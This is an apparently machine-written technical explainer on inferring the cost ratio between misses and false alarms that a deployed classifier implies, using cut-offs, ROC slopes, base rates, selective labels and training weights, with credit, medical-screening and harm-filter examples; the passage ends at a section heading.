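# Recovering the cost ratio that a trained classifier or policy acts on

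## What a cost ratio is and how a cut-off expresses one

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes. Hospitals use classifiers to pick out X-rays that may show pneumonia, banks use them to pick out loan applicants who may default, and providers of AI systems use them to pick out requests that may lead to harm. The cases a classifier is meant to catch are called *positive*, even when they are unwelcome, and all others are called *negative*. A classifier makes an error when it lets a positive case through, which is a *miss* (a false negative), or flags a negative case, which is a *false alarm* (a false positive).

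The two errors are rarely equally bad. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how the costs of errors enter the training of classifiers, uses the example of pneumonia, where a false alarm inconveniences the patient but a miss can threaten the patient's life. The *cost ratio*, R, is the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. If R is 20, one miss is as bad as 20 false alarms.

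People usually start from R and build a system to suit it, but R can also be inferred from a system's decisions. A system that cannot separate the two classes perfectly has to accept some misses to avoid some false alarms. Its *implied cost ratio* is the value of R for which its observed decisions would have the lowest total cost of any available to it. An observer can often work out this ratio even if nobody chose one.

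### Scores, cut-offs and base rates

A hypothetical filter screens a million requests a day to a chatbot. One request in 1,000 is harmful, so a day's traffic holds 1,000 harmful requests and 999,000 harmless ones. The share of positive cases (here, harmful requests) in the real traffic is the *base rate*. It often differs from the *training share*, the share of positive cases in the data the filter learned from, because engineers add copies of rare positive examples or remove common negative ones.

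The filter gives each request a numerical *score* and flags the request if the score reaches the *cut-off*. Suppose that at today's cut-off it flags 900 of the harmful requests and 9,990 of the harmless ones. Its true positive rate is then 90% and its false positive rate is 1%. This pair of rates is its *operating point*. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic curve) consists of all the operating points that one scoring model can reach as its cut-off changes.

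A small move of the cut-off changes the decision only for *marginal cases*, whose scores lie right at the cut-off. These are the cases that matter for recovering R. The filter would flag a near-certain bomb-making request under almost any ratio, so an observer learns almost nothing about R from seeing it flagged.

Scores can be on any scale, but the simplest calculations need them to be *calibrated*, meaning that each score equals the observed frequency of positive cases among the cases that receive it. In an example from *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019), a calibrated model gives 100 women a 30% risk of cancer, and we expect to find 30 malignancies among them. In the filter, a calibrated score of 0.01 means that one in a hundred requests with that score is harmful. This rate is low, but it is ten times the base rate.

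### The cost matrix has one number in it that matters

Each request ends in one of four outcomes, and each outcome has a cost:

| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Let through | C_TN | C_FN |
| Flag | C_FP | C_TP |

The subscripts stand for true negative, false negative, false positive and true positive. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. Flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_FP + p × C_TP on average, and letting it through costs (1 − p) × C_TN + p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore at least as cheap when

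(1 − p) × (C_FP − C_TN) ≤ p × (C_FN − C_TP).

The cut-off depends on only two differences in cost: how much more a false alarm costs than correctly passing a harmless request, and how much more a miss costs than a catch. Elkan (2001), in the standard reference, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, requires both differences to be positive. If a false alarm cost no more than a correct pass, the best policy would be to flag everything. If a miss cost no more than a catch, the best policy would be to flag nothing.

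The reduction goes one step further. Adding a constant to one column of the matrix changes no decision, as Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, point out, because the constant cancels within its bracket. So one can subtract C_TN from the harmless column and C_TP from the harmful column, which leaves zeros for both correct decisions. Multiplying everything by a positive number changes only the unit of account. Four costs, less two column constants and one unit, leave a single free number, and that number is R. (Elkan shifts the whole matrix by one constant rather than column by column, and so counts two degrees of freedom in the matrix but one in the decisions.)

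With C_FP and C_FN now standing for costs measured against the correct decision, the inequality turns into Elkan's cut-off rule. Flag when the probability is at least

p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) = 1 / (1 + R).

The base rate does not appear in the formula, because a calibrated probability already takes it into account.

### From the cut-off back to the ratio

Solving the rule for R gives

R = (1 − p*) / p*.

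With a cut-off of 0.01, a hundred requests right at the cut-off contain one harmful request and 99 harmless ones. Flagging them all produces 99 false alarms, and letting them all through produces one miss. If the cut-off is in the right place, these two options cost the same, so one miss costs as much as 99 false alarms.

| Cut-off p* | Implied R | Likelihood ratio needed to reach the cut-off, at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 |
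|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 999 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 111 |
| 0.01 | 99 | about 10 |

The *likelihood ratio* in the last column is how many times more probable a given score is among positive cases than among negative ones. The odds that a random request is harmful are 1 to 999, so its score needs a likelihood ratio of 999 to bring those odds to even, which corresponds to a cut-off of 0.5. A filter with that cut-off may well flag nothing all day, and that would be the correct behaviour if misses and false alarms cost the same. Ling and Sheng note that for rare classes in general, predicting "negative" for every case is often the best policy when costs are equal and the training data match the cases met in use.

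When cut-offs are low, a small difference between them means a large difference in R. Doctors offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer exceeds some level, and *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) lists three levels in use: 1.66%, 2% and 3%. If the risk estimates are calibrated, those levels imply ratios of about 59, 49 and 32. Experts who choose 1.66% therefore treat leaving a future patient untreated as nearly twice as bad as experts who choose 3% do, although their cut-offs differ by little more than one percentage point.

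The phrase "cost ratio" has a second meaning in this literature that is easy to confuse with the first. Flores and colleagues use a model that Anders Ångström published in 1922 for weather warnings, in which taking precautions costs C whether or not the storm comes, and failing to take them before a storm costs L. Their cost ratio is C/L, which equals the best cut-off. A false alarm costs C more than the correct decision, but a miss costs only L − C more, since the correct decision would also have cost C. R is therefore (L − C)/C, not L/C. With L at 100 and C at 1, the cut-off is 0.01 and R is 99. Using L/C for R makes little difference there, since it gives 100, but at a cut-off of 0.5 it gives 2 when R is 1.

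### Costs need one baseline

The four costs are easy to get wrong, as a well-known dataset shows. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) classifies 1,000 bank customers as good or bad credit risks and includes a cost matrix. Accepting a bad customer costs 5, rejecting a good one costs 1, and both correct decisions cost 0. The bad customers are the positive cases, so accepting one is a miss.

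Elkan objected that no bank could keep its accounts this way. Rejecting an applicant has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both entries for "reject" must be equal. The matrix instead counts the forgone profit on a rejected good customer as a cost, but gives no credit for the profit on an accepted one. Elkan compared two sets of four customers. In the first, the bank accepts one good and one bad customer and rejects one of each. It earns 1 and loses 5, so its assets fall by 4. In the second, it lends to four good customers, and its assets rise by 4. The difference is 8, but the matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of 6.

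The objection is correct about the totals but doesn't change the decisions. If costs are measured from the bank's position before it decides, both rejections cost 0, accepting a bad customer costs 5, and accepting a good one costs −1. A miss is still 5 worse than the correct decision, and a false alarm is still 1 worse. It follows from the column rule that R is 5 and the cut-off is 1/6 under either matrix.

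Mixed baselines change decisions when they count the same money twice. Suppose an analyst enters a cost of −1 for the profit on an accepted good customer and also a cost of 1 for the profit lost on a rejected one. A false alarm then appears to cost 2 more than the correct decision. R drops to 2.5 and the cut-off rises from 0.17 to 0.29, so the bank would lend to many people it should turn away.

The more common mistake is probably to forget that a caught case has costs too. In an ovarian cancer model, Wynants and colleagues define cost as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness: 95 for a miss, 15 for a cancer that doctors find and treat, 5 for an unnecessary operation and 0 for a healthy woman left alone. A miss costs 80 more than a treated cancer, so R is 80/5, or 16, and the cut-off is 5/85, or about 6%. Ignoring the cost of a treated cancer would give an R of 95/5,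 or 19. The same correction applies to the filter. If a harmful answer does 100 units of damage, and 40 of every 100 people whom the filter turns away find the material elsewhere, a catch still costs 40 on average, so a miss costs only 60 more.

Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of card fraud, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 in annoyance, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. R is then 120/22, or about 5.5, for a $100 payment and 1,020/40, or 25.5, for a $1,000 payment. A bank that uses one cut-off for every payment acts on a single ratio, which fits these costs for at most one size of payment. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) addresses this by using a separate cut-off for each record.

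### What goes wrong when scores are not calibrated

The formula R = (1 − p*) / p* assumes that scores are calibrated probabilities, and often they are not. The German credit data can show the resulting error because their cost ratio is known to be 5. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a worked example in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, trains a model on these data and searches for the cut-off with the lowest total cost under the 5-to-1 matrix. Cross-validation, which tunes the cut-off on customers held back from training, gave 0.02. Tuning on the same customers used to train the model gave 0.28. Neither is close to 1/6, the cut-off that a ratio of 5 implies for calibrated scores. An outsider who saw only the cut-offs and assumed calibrated scores would report ratios of 49 and 2.6.

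The developers put the 0.28 down to overfitting. The 0.02 was not a bad choice, though: on fresh customers it cut the total cost from 232, at the default cut-off of 0.5, to 134. Presumably the model's scores were too extreme, or fewer than 1,000 customers were too few to pin the cut-off down, or both. (The same page gives the theoretical cut-off as "1/5 of the cost ratio". Elkan's rule gives 1/6; a cut-off of 1/5 would be right if rejecting a bad customer also cost 1, as in Ångström's model.)

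The cost ratio can be recovered from outcomes without reading the score as a probability. In their proof of the cut-off rule, Flores and colleagues show that at the best cut-off the actual frequency of positive cases among marginal cases equals the cost parameter, and this step does not need calibrated scores. So if q is the share of marginal cases that turn out to be positive, R = (1 − q) / q, whatever score the software gives them. This share has to come from the population in which the system is used. In the German data 30% of customers are bad, but according to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version, bad credits were heavily oversampled. A model that matches this training share will overstate the risk of the bank's ordinary applicants.

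### The stated ratio, the training weight and the implied ratio

Three different numbers go by the name of "the cost ratio" in conversation, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

The *stated ratio* is the one people say they want. It expresses their values, whether or not any system acts on it. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking people how many false positives they would tolerate to find one true positive. Someone who answers 16 for ovarian surgery should want a cut-off of 1/17, about 6%. A more risk-averse person might choose a cut-off of 1%, which is a ratio of 99.

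The *training weight* is the extra weight that positive examples get during training, either through the loss function (the formula for error that training reduces) or resampling. Elkan's paper includes a theorem on how much to rebalance the examples to obtain a desired cut-off. Engineers also use weights for reasons unrelated to costs, such as a shortage of positive examples, so a weight of 99 in the code is weak evidence that anyone thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

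The implied cost ratio depends on what the finished system does, including its cut-off. Autor and colleagues compare two ways of using an objective of 99 to 1, either as a weight in training or as an adjustment to the predictions of a model trained without weights. Weighting inflates the predictions. With a weight of 99, a model that has learned the true probabilities outputs 0.5 for a case whose real probability is 0.01. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) offers a method for recovering the likelihoods from such a miscalibrated model.

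In the ideal case, then, training without weights and cutting at 0.01 implies an R of 99, and so does training with a weight of 99 and cutting at 0.5. But an engineer who believes R should be 99, trains with that weight and also sets the cut-off to 0.01 has applied the ratio twice. The filter then flags requests whose real chance of being harmful is as low as 1 in 9,802, so its implied ratio is 99 × 99, or 9,801.

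For this reason the implied ratio is only an "as if" description. Autor and colleagues use the same phrase for their own model, which treats a learning machine as though it first formed probabilities and then chose a prediction, though the machine need not work that way. A filter with calibrated scores and a cut-off of 0.5 behaves as if a miss were as bad as a false alarm. Its makers may believe that, or they may never have changed the default setting, but the implied ratio is the same in both cases. The description attributes no intention to the makers or the filter. It also doesn't fit every pattern of decisions, because some patterns don't minimize cost under any ratio.

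## Reading the ratio from a deployed operating point

Outsiders rarely see a system's scores, which may not be calibrated. Error rates are easier to get, because hospitals and companies often publish them and a regulator can ask for them. A true positive rate, a false positive rate and a base rate are nearly enough to recover R. An outsider also needs to know how fast the true positive rate would change relative to the false positive rate if the operator moved the cut-off slightly.

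### The slope formula

Write π for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. The average cost per case is

π × (1 − TPR) × C_FN + (1 − π) × FPR × C_FP.

Suppose the operator lowers the cut-off slightly, which raises the two rates by ΔTPR and ΔFPR. The move saves π × ΔTPR × C_FN in misses and adds (1 − π) × ΔFPR × C_FP in false alarms. If the saving were larger than the addition, a lower cut-off would be cheaper. If it were smaller, a higher one would be. At the cheapest cut-off the two amounts are equal, so

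ΔTPR / ΔFPR = (1 − π) / (π × R).

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve at the operating point. Calling it s and solving for R gives

R = (1 − π) / (π × s).

The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* derives the same condition with calculus. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, derive it from lines that join operating points of equal cost. In one of their examples, negatives outnumber positives by five to one. The best operating point is where the slope is 5 if both errors cost the same, and where the slope is 1/5 if a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm.

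The slope is also the likelihood ratio at the cut-off. When the cut-off moves down past a narrow band of scores, TPR rises by the share of positive cases in that band and FPR rises by the share of negative cases in it. The first share divided by the second is the likelihood ratio of those scores. Multiplying each share by the size of its class gives the number of cases, so the band holds (1 − π) / (π × s) negatives for every positive. This agrees with the earlier rule that R is the number of negatives per positive among marginal cases. An auditor can therefore calculate R from the slope and the base rate, or count the negatives and positives near the cut-off.

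Engineers usually use the formula in the other direction, to find the cut-off for an assumed cost ratio. Li, Pinsky and Dubrawski (2022) did this for ratios of 1, 3 and 1/3 in *Automated Assessment of Cardiovascular Sufficiency Using Non-Invasive Physiological Data*. *A comparison of C/B ratios* (1999) collected the ratios that medical studies had assumed for this purpose, which ranged from 0.0025 for tuberculosis screening to 2.7 for restoring decayed teeth. These ratios have the cost of a false alarm in the numerator, so they correspond to values of R from 400 down to 0.37.

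We can infer R from behaviour only if the ROC curve gets steadily flatter from left to right. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, notes that the curve must have this shape if the decision maker knows the score distributions of both classes and uses them properly. Where the curve gets steeper instead, a cut-off that satisfies the equation can have a higher expected cost than any other cut-off near it.

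### Marginal errors and average errors

Suppose a classifier's scores are normally distributed in each class with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for negatives and 2 for positives. The likelihood ratio at score t is then e^(2t − 2). At a cut-off of 2, it is e², or 7.39. A base rate of 1% means there are 99 negatives per positive, so R = 99 / 7.39 = 13.4.

Of 10,000 cases, 100 are positive. The classifier catches 50 of them, misses the other 50, and flags 225 of the 9,900 negatives. That makes 4.5 false alarms per miss, which is off by a factor of three as an estimate of how many false alarms the operator treats as being as bad as one miss.

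The counts include every error the classifier makes, but a small change in the cut-off affects only cases near it. Lowering the cut-off from 2 to 1.9 would catch 4 more positives and add 59 false alarms, or 14.8 per extra positive caught. Raising it to 2.1 would miss 4 more positives and avoid 48 false alarms, or 12.1 per extra positive missed. An operator who does neither acts as if R were between 12.1 and 14.8, and considering smaller moves narrows that range towards 13.4.

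Precision, the share of flags that are correct, has the same problem, because most of the catches it counts are far from marginal. Here it is 50 out of 275, or 18%, which again means 4.5 false alarms per catch. The two figures match only because the classifier catches exactly half the positives.

The error counts can vary widely while R stays fixed. In the table below, three classifiers differ in how well they separate the classes, and each operator sets the cut-off that minimizes expected cost for an R of 13.4 at a base rate of 1%.

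| Distance between the class means | Cut-off | False alarms per miss | False alarms per catch | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 2.5 | 0.66 | 9.2 | 10% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 18% |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.17 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 35% |

These operators all make the same trade. Ranking them by false alarms per miss would wrongly suggest that the third worries about misses eleven times as much as the first, and ranking them by false alarms per catch would wrongly suggest that the first worries roughly five times as much as the third.

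Breast cancer screening shows the same gap in real data. Van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, asked 21 Dutch radiologists to score each mammogram for suspicion during their normal work, then followed the women for two years. The radiologists marked 921 of 40,829 readings as abnormal. Of these, 236 involved cancer and 685 were false alarms, or 2.9 false alarms per cancer found. The radiologists missed cancer in 79 readings, so there were 8.7 false alarms per miss.

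The marginal figures are much higher. The study estimates that marking another 0.5% of readings as abnormal would find 0.14 more cancers per 1,000 readings, or about 35 false alarms per extra cancer. Marking 0.5% fewer would miss 0.27 more cancers per 1,000 readings and avoid about 17 or 18 false alarms for each. If current practice is optimal, R for a single reading is between about 18 and 35.

Van der Waal and colleagues also conclude that the radiologists' operating point seems to optimize the trade-off, because it sits just past a sharp bend in the curve. The bend doesn't establish this, because every point on a steadily flattening curve is the best one for some value of R. A sharp bend only means that a wide range of values would justify the same point. Whether the Dutch point is optimal depends on whether a missed cancer is 18 to 35 times as bad as a needless recall.

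### Bounds from a few published points

Developers seldom publish a whole ROC curve, but they sometimes give the error rates at two or three settings. Suppose the base rate of fraud is 2% and a fraud detector has three published operating points, written as (false positive rate, true positive rate): (0.01, 0.40), (0.03, 0.60) and (0.08, 0.70). A bank uses the middle one.

The slope from the first point to the middle one is 0.20 / 0.02 = 10, and from the middle one to the last it is 0.10 / 0.05 = 2. There are 49 negatives per positive. Preferring the middle point to the first therefore implies an R of at least 49/10 = 4.9, and preferring it to the last implies an R of at most 49/2 = 24.5. The counts per 10,000 cases make this concrete:

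| Setting | Caught (of 200) | False alarms (of 9,800) | Cheapest when R is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | below 1.2 |
| (0.01, 0.40) | 80 | 98 | 1.2 to 4.9 |
| (0.03, 0.60) | 120 | 294 | 4.9 to 24.5 |
| (0.08, 0.70) | 140 | 784 | 24.5 to 150 |
| Flag everything | 200 | 9,800 | above 150 |

The bounds also hold if the bank could have chosen unpublished settings between these points, as long as the full curve steadily flattens. *Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2005) gives the general rule that a point on the curve is the best one when the right-hand side of the slope equation lies between the slopes of the two segments that meet there. The bounds get wider if the base rate is uncertain. With a base rate anywhere from 1% to 3%, the middle point implies only that R is between 3.2 and 49.5. *The VOROS* (Ratigan and Cowen, 2025) extends ROC analysis to cases where an analyst knows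 only ranges for the costs and the class balance.

A single operating point bounds R, because every operator could also flag nothing or flag everything. R must be at least the number of false alarms per catch to beat flagging nothing, and at most the number of correct passes per miss to beat flagging everything. The chatbot filter described earlier caught 900 harmful requests, missed 100, flagged 9,990 harmless ones and passed 989,010, so its R is between 11.1 and 9,890. This range is very wide, but it shows that precision can legitimately be used to set a floor for R.

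Drummond and Holte call the range over which a classifier beats both trivial policies its operating range. Researchers can overlook this range. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced an earlier experiment that had compared training methods on sonar data at cost ratios of 1:1, 2:1, 5:1 and 10:1. The classifiers trained by oversampling were worth using only when R was between about 0.34 and 2.6. At 5:1 and 10:1, giving every case the same label would have had a lower cost than using any of them.

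They also have a way of drawing the comparison that shows how much is at stake. Each operating point becomes a straight *cost line*. The horizontal axis is x = πR / (πR + 1 − π), which combines the base rate and R into one number between 0 and 1. The height of the line is the expected cost as a fraction of the worst possible cost:

FPR × (1 − x) + (1 − TPR) × x.

Each setting's line runs from its false positive rate at the left edge to its miss rate at the right edge, and the setting with the lowest line at a given x has the lowest expected cost there. In the fraud example, the middle setting's line is lowest from x = 0.09 to x = 0.33, which correspond to cost ratios of 4.9 and 24.5.

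A choice of setting is stronger evidence about R when the cost lines are further apart. At an R of 10, the three settings cost 1,298, 1,094 and 1,384 per 10,000 cases, in units of one false alarm, so the middle one is clearly best. At an R of 5, the first costs 698 and the middle one 694, so a bank that believed R was 5 might use either without noticing the difference. This is why R is uncertain near its bounds, even when the error rates are exact.

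### A point that no ratio can justify

If the middle point moves to (0.03, 0.45) and the others stay the same, the bank catches 90 frauds at the middle setting. Compared with the first setting, it gains 10 catches for 196 extra false alarms, which is worthwhile only if R is at least 19.6. Compared with the last setting, it gives up 50 catches to avoid 490 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if R is at most 9.8, so no value of R meets both conditions.

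On an ROC graph, the new point lies below the straight line between its neighbours. The bank could reach that line by using the first setting for a random five-sevenths of payments and the last for the rest. It would then catch 97 frauds instead of 90 at the same 3% false positive rate. Drummond and Holte describe this kind of mixture in *Explicitly Representing Expected Cost*, and show that the lowest cost lines correspond exactly to the upper *convex hull* of the operating points. The hull is the outline of a string stretched over the top of the points from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Provost and Fawcett state the general result that a classifier is optimal for some combination of costs and base rate if and only if it lies on this hull.

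A dip in published figures may also be noise. Metz gives the standard error of a true positive rate as √(TPR × (1 − TPR) / (n − 1)), where n is the number of positive cases. With 100 frauds in the test set, the standard error at a rate of 0.45 is 0.05, so a point 0.036 below the line is too little evidence to call the bank incoherent. With 5,000 frauds, the standard error is 0.007, and the same gap would be enough.

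### A base rate wrong by a factor of ten

R is proportional to (1 − π) / π, so when positives are rare, a tenfold error in the base rate causes about a tenfold error in R. The worked example above has an R of 13.4 at a base rate of 1%. With the same error rates, R would be 999 / 7.39, or 135, at a base rate of 0.1%, and 9 / 7.39, or 1.2, at a base rate of 10%.

Assuming the wrong prevalence can badly distort the recovered cost ratio. In an example from the National Academies, early detection of a disease gains half a year of life and a false positive loses 0.05 years, so R is 10. If 10% of the population has the disease, the best operating point has a slope of 0.90, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 17%. If 1% has it, the slope should be 9.9, and the rates fall to 42% and 1%. An auditor who observes 42% and 1% but believes that 10% of people have the disease would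 calculate R as 9 / 9.9, or 0.91. The auditor would then report that the screeners consider a false alarm slightly worse than a missed case, when they count a miss as ten times worse.

Such mistakes are easy to make because the share of positives in the test data can differ from both the training share and the base rate, as Drummond and Holte point out. They mention a standard DNA dataset with equal numbers of positives and negatives, although the ratio in real DNA is more like 1 to 20. An auditor who used the dataset's share of positives would understate R by a factor of about 20.

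The base rate can also change while the cut-off stays the same, so an implied ratio should be reported with its date. If fraud doubles from 1% to 2% of cases and nobody adjusts the classifier in the worked example, its implied ratio falls from 13.4 to 6.6, even though the bank's view of the costs has not changed.

### A procedure for an auditor

The most direct method is to sample marginal cases and count the positives, because the calculation then doesn't require the base rate.

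1. Define a positive case and a period, and ask the operator for the score, the decision and the date of every case in that period, including the cases that the system let through. Ask for every change to the cut-off, for any separate cut-offs for particular groups, and for rules that override the score, such as a blocklist. Each cut-off needs its own estimate. Test results on a benchmark are a poor substitute, since, as Metz points out, the ROC curve depends on the mix of easy and hard positives.

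2. Take a random sample of cases from a narrow band that extends equally far on both sides of the cut-off. In the worked example, the band from 1.9 to 2.1 contains 13.5 negatives per positive, close to the true 13.4. The band from 1.5 to 2.5 contains 15.7. A band on the flagged side only, from 2 to 2.5, contains 8.5. It's worth repeating the estimate with a band half as wide, and if the answer moves a lot, the first band was too wide.

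3. Have people label the sample without seeing the scores or the decisions. Metz asks for a standard of truth that is independent of the test and considerably more reliable than it. Small error rates matter here because positives are rare even at the cut-off. If labellers catch every real positive but wrongly mark 2% of the harmless cases as harmful, the estimate in the worked example falls from 13.4 to 10.4.

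4. Calculate R = (1 − q) / q, where q is the share of positives in the sample, and put an interval on q first. The Wilson score interval, a standard choice for proportions, works well for small shares. With 7 positives among 100 marginal cases, R is 13.3 and the 95% interval runs from 6.3 to 28. With 69 among 1,000, R is 13.5 and the interval runs from 10.6 to 17.2. The number of positives is what limits precision. The narrow band in the worked example holds only 115 of every 10,000 cases, so 1,000 marginal cases take about 87,000 cases of traffic.

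5. Check the result against the slope formula, using the error rates at two nearby cut-offs and the best available base rate. If the two answers disagree by more than their intervals allow, the likely culprits are the base rate or a test set that doesn't resemble the traffic.

Simple intervals assume independent cases. If a few reviewers or users account for many cases, the auditor should resample the reviewers or users first, then the cases within each. Van der Waal and colleagues did this with their radiologists, drawing 1,000 resamples to get intervals for their curves.

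When the slope comes from a fitted curve, the analysts' choices may add more uncertainty than sampling error does. In *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013) used the slope at the clinical operating point to estimate what amounts to R for mammography. Using data from one set of trials, they got values between 66 and 227, depending on the rating scale, the length of follow-up, the probability model and how much of the curve they fitted. They argue for 162, plus or minus 14%. A reader who saw only that margin would not know that other defensible choices could give less than half that value. Auditors should publish the results under every reasonable set of choices.

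If the operator won't release scores but will run an experiment, it can lower the cut-off in a silent test, without acting on the new flags, and hand over the additional flagged cases. Labelling those cases directly gives the number of false alarms per extra catch. The misses that remain below the new cut-off don't matter, because they are the same under both settings. Samuelson and Abbey show a related result in *Using Relative Statistics and Approximate Disease Prevalence to Compare Screening Tests*. For two tests on the same population, the ratio of their true positive rates and the ratio of an expected utility measure can both be calculated without following up patients who test negative.

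### Labels collected only for flagged cases

All of this is harder when the true outcomes are known only for cases that were decided one way. A moderation team reviews only the posts that a classifier flags. A bank sees whether borrowers repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have. Researchers call these *selective labels*. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from laboratory testing, hiring, credit and content moderation. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes bail, where detaining someone before trial hides the outcome that a risk score is supposed to predict.

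The direction of the bias depends on which cases lack labels. If only flagged cases have labels, the auditor knows the false alarms and the catches but not the misses. Treating the flagged cases as marginal gives a figure that is too low, since most of them score above the cut-off. In the worked example it gives 4.5 instead of 13.4, and restricting the sample to scores between 2 and 2.5 only raises it to 8.5. If the auditor counts only the 50 positives that the classifier caught, the base rate appears to be 0.5% and the true positive rate appears to be 100%, so the slope formula also gives a wrong result. The lower bound from precision is still valid. If only passed cases have labels, as in lending and bail, the upper bound, which is the number of correct passes per miss, is still valid.

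The problem gets worse if people choose which cases to label using information that the system lacks. Among cases with the same score, let a be the chance that a positive case gets a label and b the chance that a negative one does. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a positive among the labelled cases are a/b times the true odds, so the estimate of R is b/a times its true value. If user complaints lead reviewers to check 40% of the harmful marginal requests but only 20% of the harmless ones, the estimate is half its true value, and a larger sample won't correct the error.

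Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) to predict which patients would need a blocked heart artery reopened or bypassed. Doctors can establish this only through an invasive test, and they tend to give it to a patient with a normal ECG when something else worries them. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore sicker than untested patients whose ECGs look the same. The models ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 74% to 77% of the time among tested patients, but 38% to 48% of the time among untested patients, which is worse than chance.

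The second range is for a slightly different outcome, serious cardiac events within 30 days, because untested patients have no diagnosis. That could explain part of the drop but can't easily explain all of it, since models trained on forms of the disease visible on an ECG still scored 68% to 71%, while one trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 31%. An auditor couldn't reliably infer anything about the untested patients from an ROC slope measured on the tested ones.

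Statistical corrections rely on assumptions that the data can't confirm. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that the average loss over the whole population isn't identified without such assumptions, and proposes filling in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions. An audit's result would then depend on predictions for exactly the cases that nobody checked. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard adjustments for biased samples often fail here even when no relevant information is hidden. Under a strict cut-off, for example, an unflagged case has no chance of getting a label, so reweighting the flagged cases can't make up for its absence.

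The reliable remedy is to make the choice of which cases get labels partly random. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) does this for models that predict whether laboratory tests will come back abnormal. A random number generator helps determine which labels go missing, so the analyst knows each case's chance of being labelled and can correct for it. A moderation team could do the same by reviewing a random one in ten of the posts just below the cut-off and counting each of them ten times. Where flagging a case hides its outcome, as in lending, the operator would have to let some flagged cases through at random. Doing that at every score could be expensive or dangerous, but an estimate of R needs only marginal cases, and if the operator's cut-off is set correctly, letting a marginal case through costs no more on average than flagging it.

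## How training data and class weights set the ratio

Counting positives near the cut-off requires access to traffic. Someone who can see how the engineers trained the system can often calculate R before it has made a single decision. The calculation needs four numbers: the cut-off, the training weight, the training share and the base rate. It is easiest in odds, here meaning positives per negative, so a share of 20% is odds of 1/4. The *accounting identity* is

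R = [(1 − cut-off) / cut-off] × training weight × [training odds / deployment odds].

The training odds come from the training share, and the deployment odds come from the base rate.

### Where the identity comes from

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is positive equal the odds for a random case from the same population times the likelihood ratio of the case's features. So if a model has learned the true probabilities in its training data, the odds implied by its score equal the odds for a random training case times the likelihood ratio.

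A training weight of w changes which score minimizes the loss. Take log loss, a standard loss for classifiers. Suppose a fraction p of the training examples with certain features are positive, and the model gives all of them the score s. The average loss is

−w × p × log(s) − (1 − p) × log(1 − s).

The expected loss is lowest where s / (1 − s) = w × p / (1 − p), so the weight multiplies the odds. Caplin and colleagues prove the same result for a wider family of *proper* losses, which includes squared error. Without weights, a model minimizes a proper loss by outputting the true probability.

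On a log scale the factors add up:

log-odds of the score = log(training weight) + log(training odds) + log(likelihood ratio)

log-odds that the case is positive in deployment = log(deployment odds) + log(likelihood ratio)

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the likelihood ratio, the only term that varies from case to case. The score therefore differs from the true log-odds by a single constant for the whole system, log(training weight) + log(training odds) − log(deployment odds). Marginal cases have R negatives per positive, so their true log-odds are −log(R). Substituting this value and the cut-off into the difference, then exponentiating, gives the identity.

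The derivation rests on two assumptions, one of which is that the score is the exact optimum of a weighted proper loss. Real training only approximates this optimum, so the model can act on a different ratio from the one the identity gives.

The other assumption is that only the class shares differ between training and deployment, so the positives and negatives themselves look the same in both. Deleting harmless requests at random satisfies this assumption, but deleting only the obviously harmless ones violates it. Synthetic examples can violate it too. SMOTE, a popular method, creates new positives by interpolating between existing ones, which changes what positives look like. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, reports that the standard correction for changed class shares repairs the scores after random deletion of negatives but not after SMOTE.

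Resampling should appear in the identity only once. If an engineer puts ten copies of each harmful request in the training data, the training odds rise tenfold. A loss weight of 10 would have the same effect on the scores. An auditor who uses the training share after copying and also applies a weight of 10 for the copies will overstate R by a factor of ten.

In theory, weights, class shares and cut-offs are interchangeable. Ling and Sheng give the rule that doubling the prior probability of positives has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss or halving the cost of a false alarm. Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, found in one domain that resampling the data, moving the cut-off and changing the cost matrix all produced classifiers on the same ROC curve.

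### The filter in four set-ups

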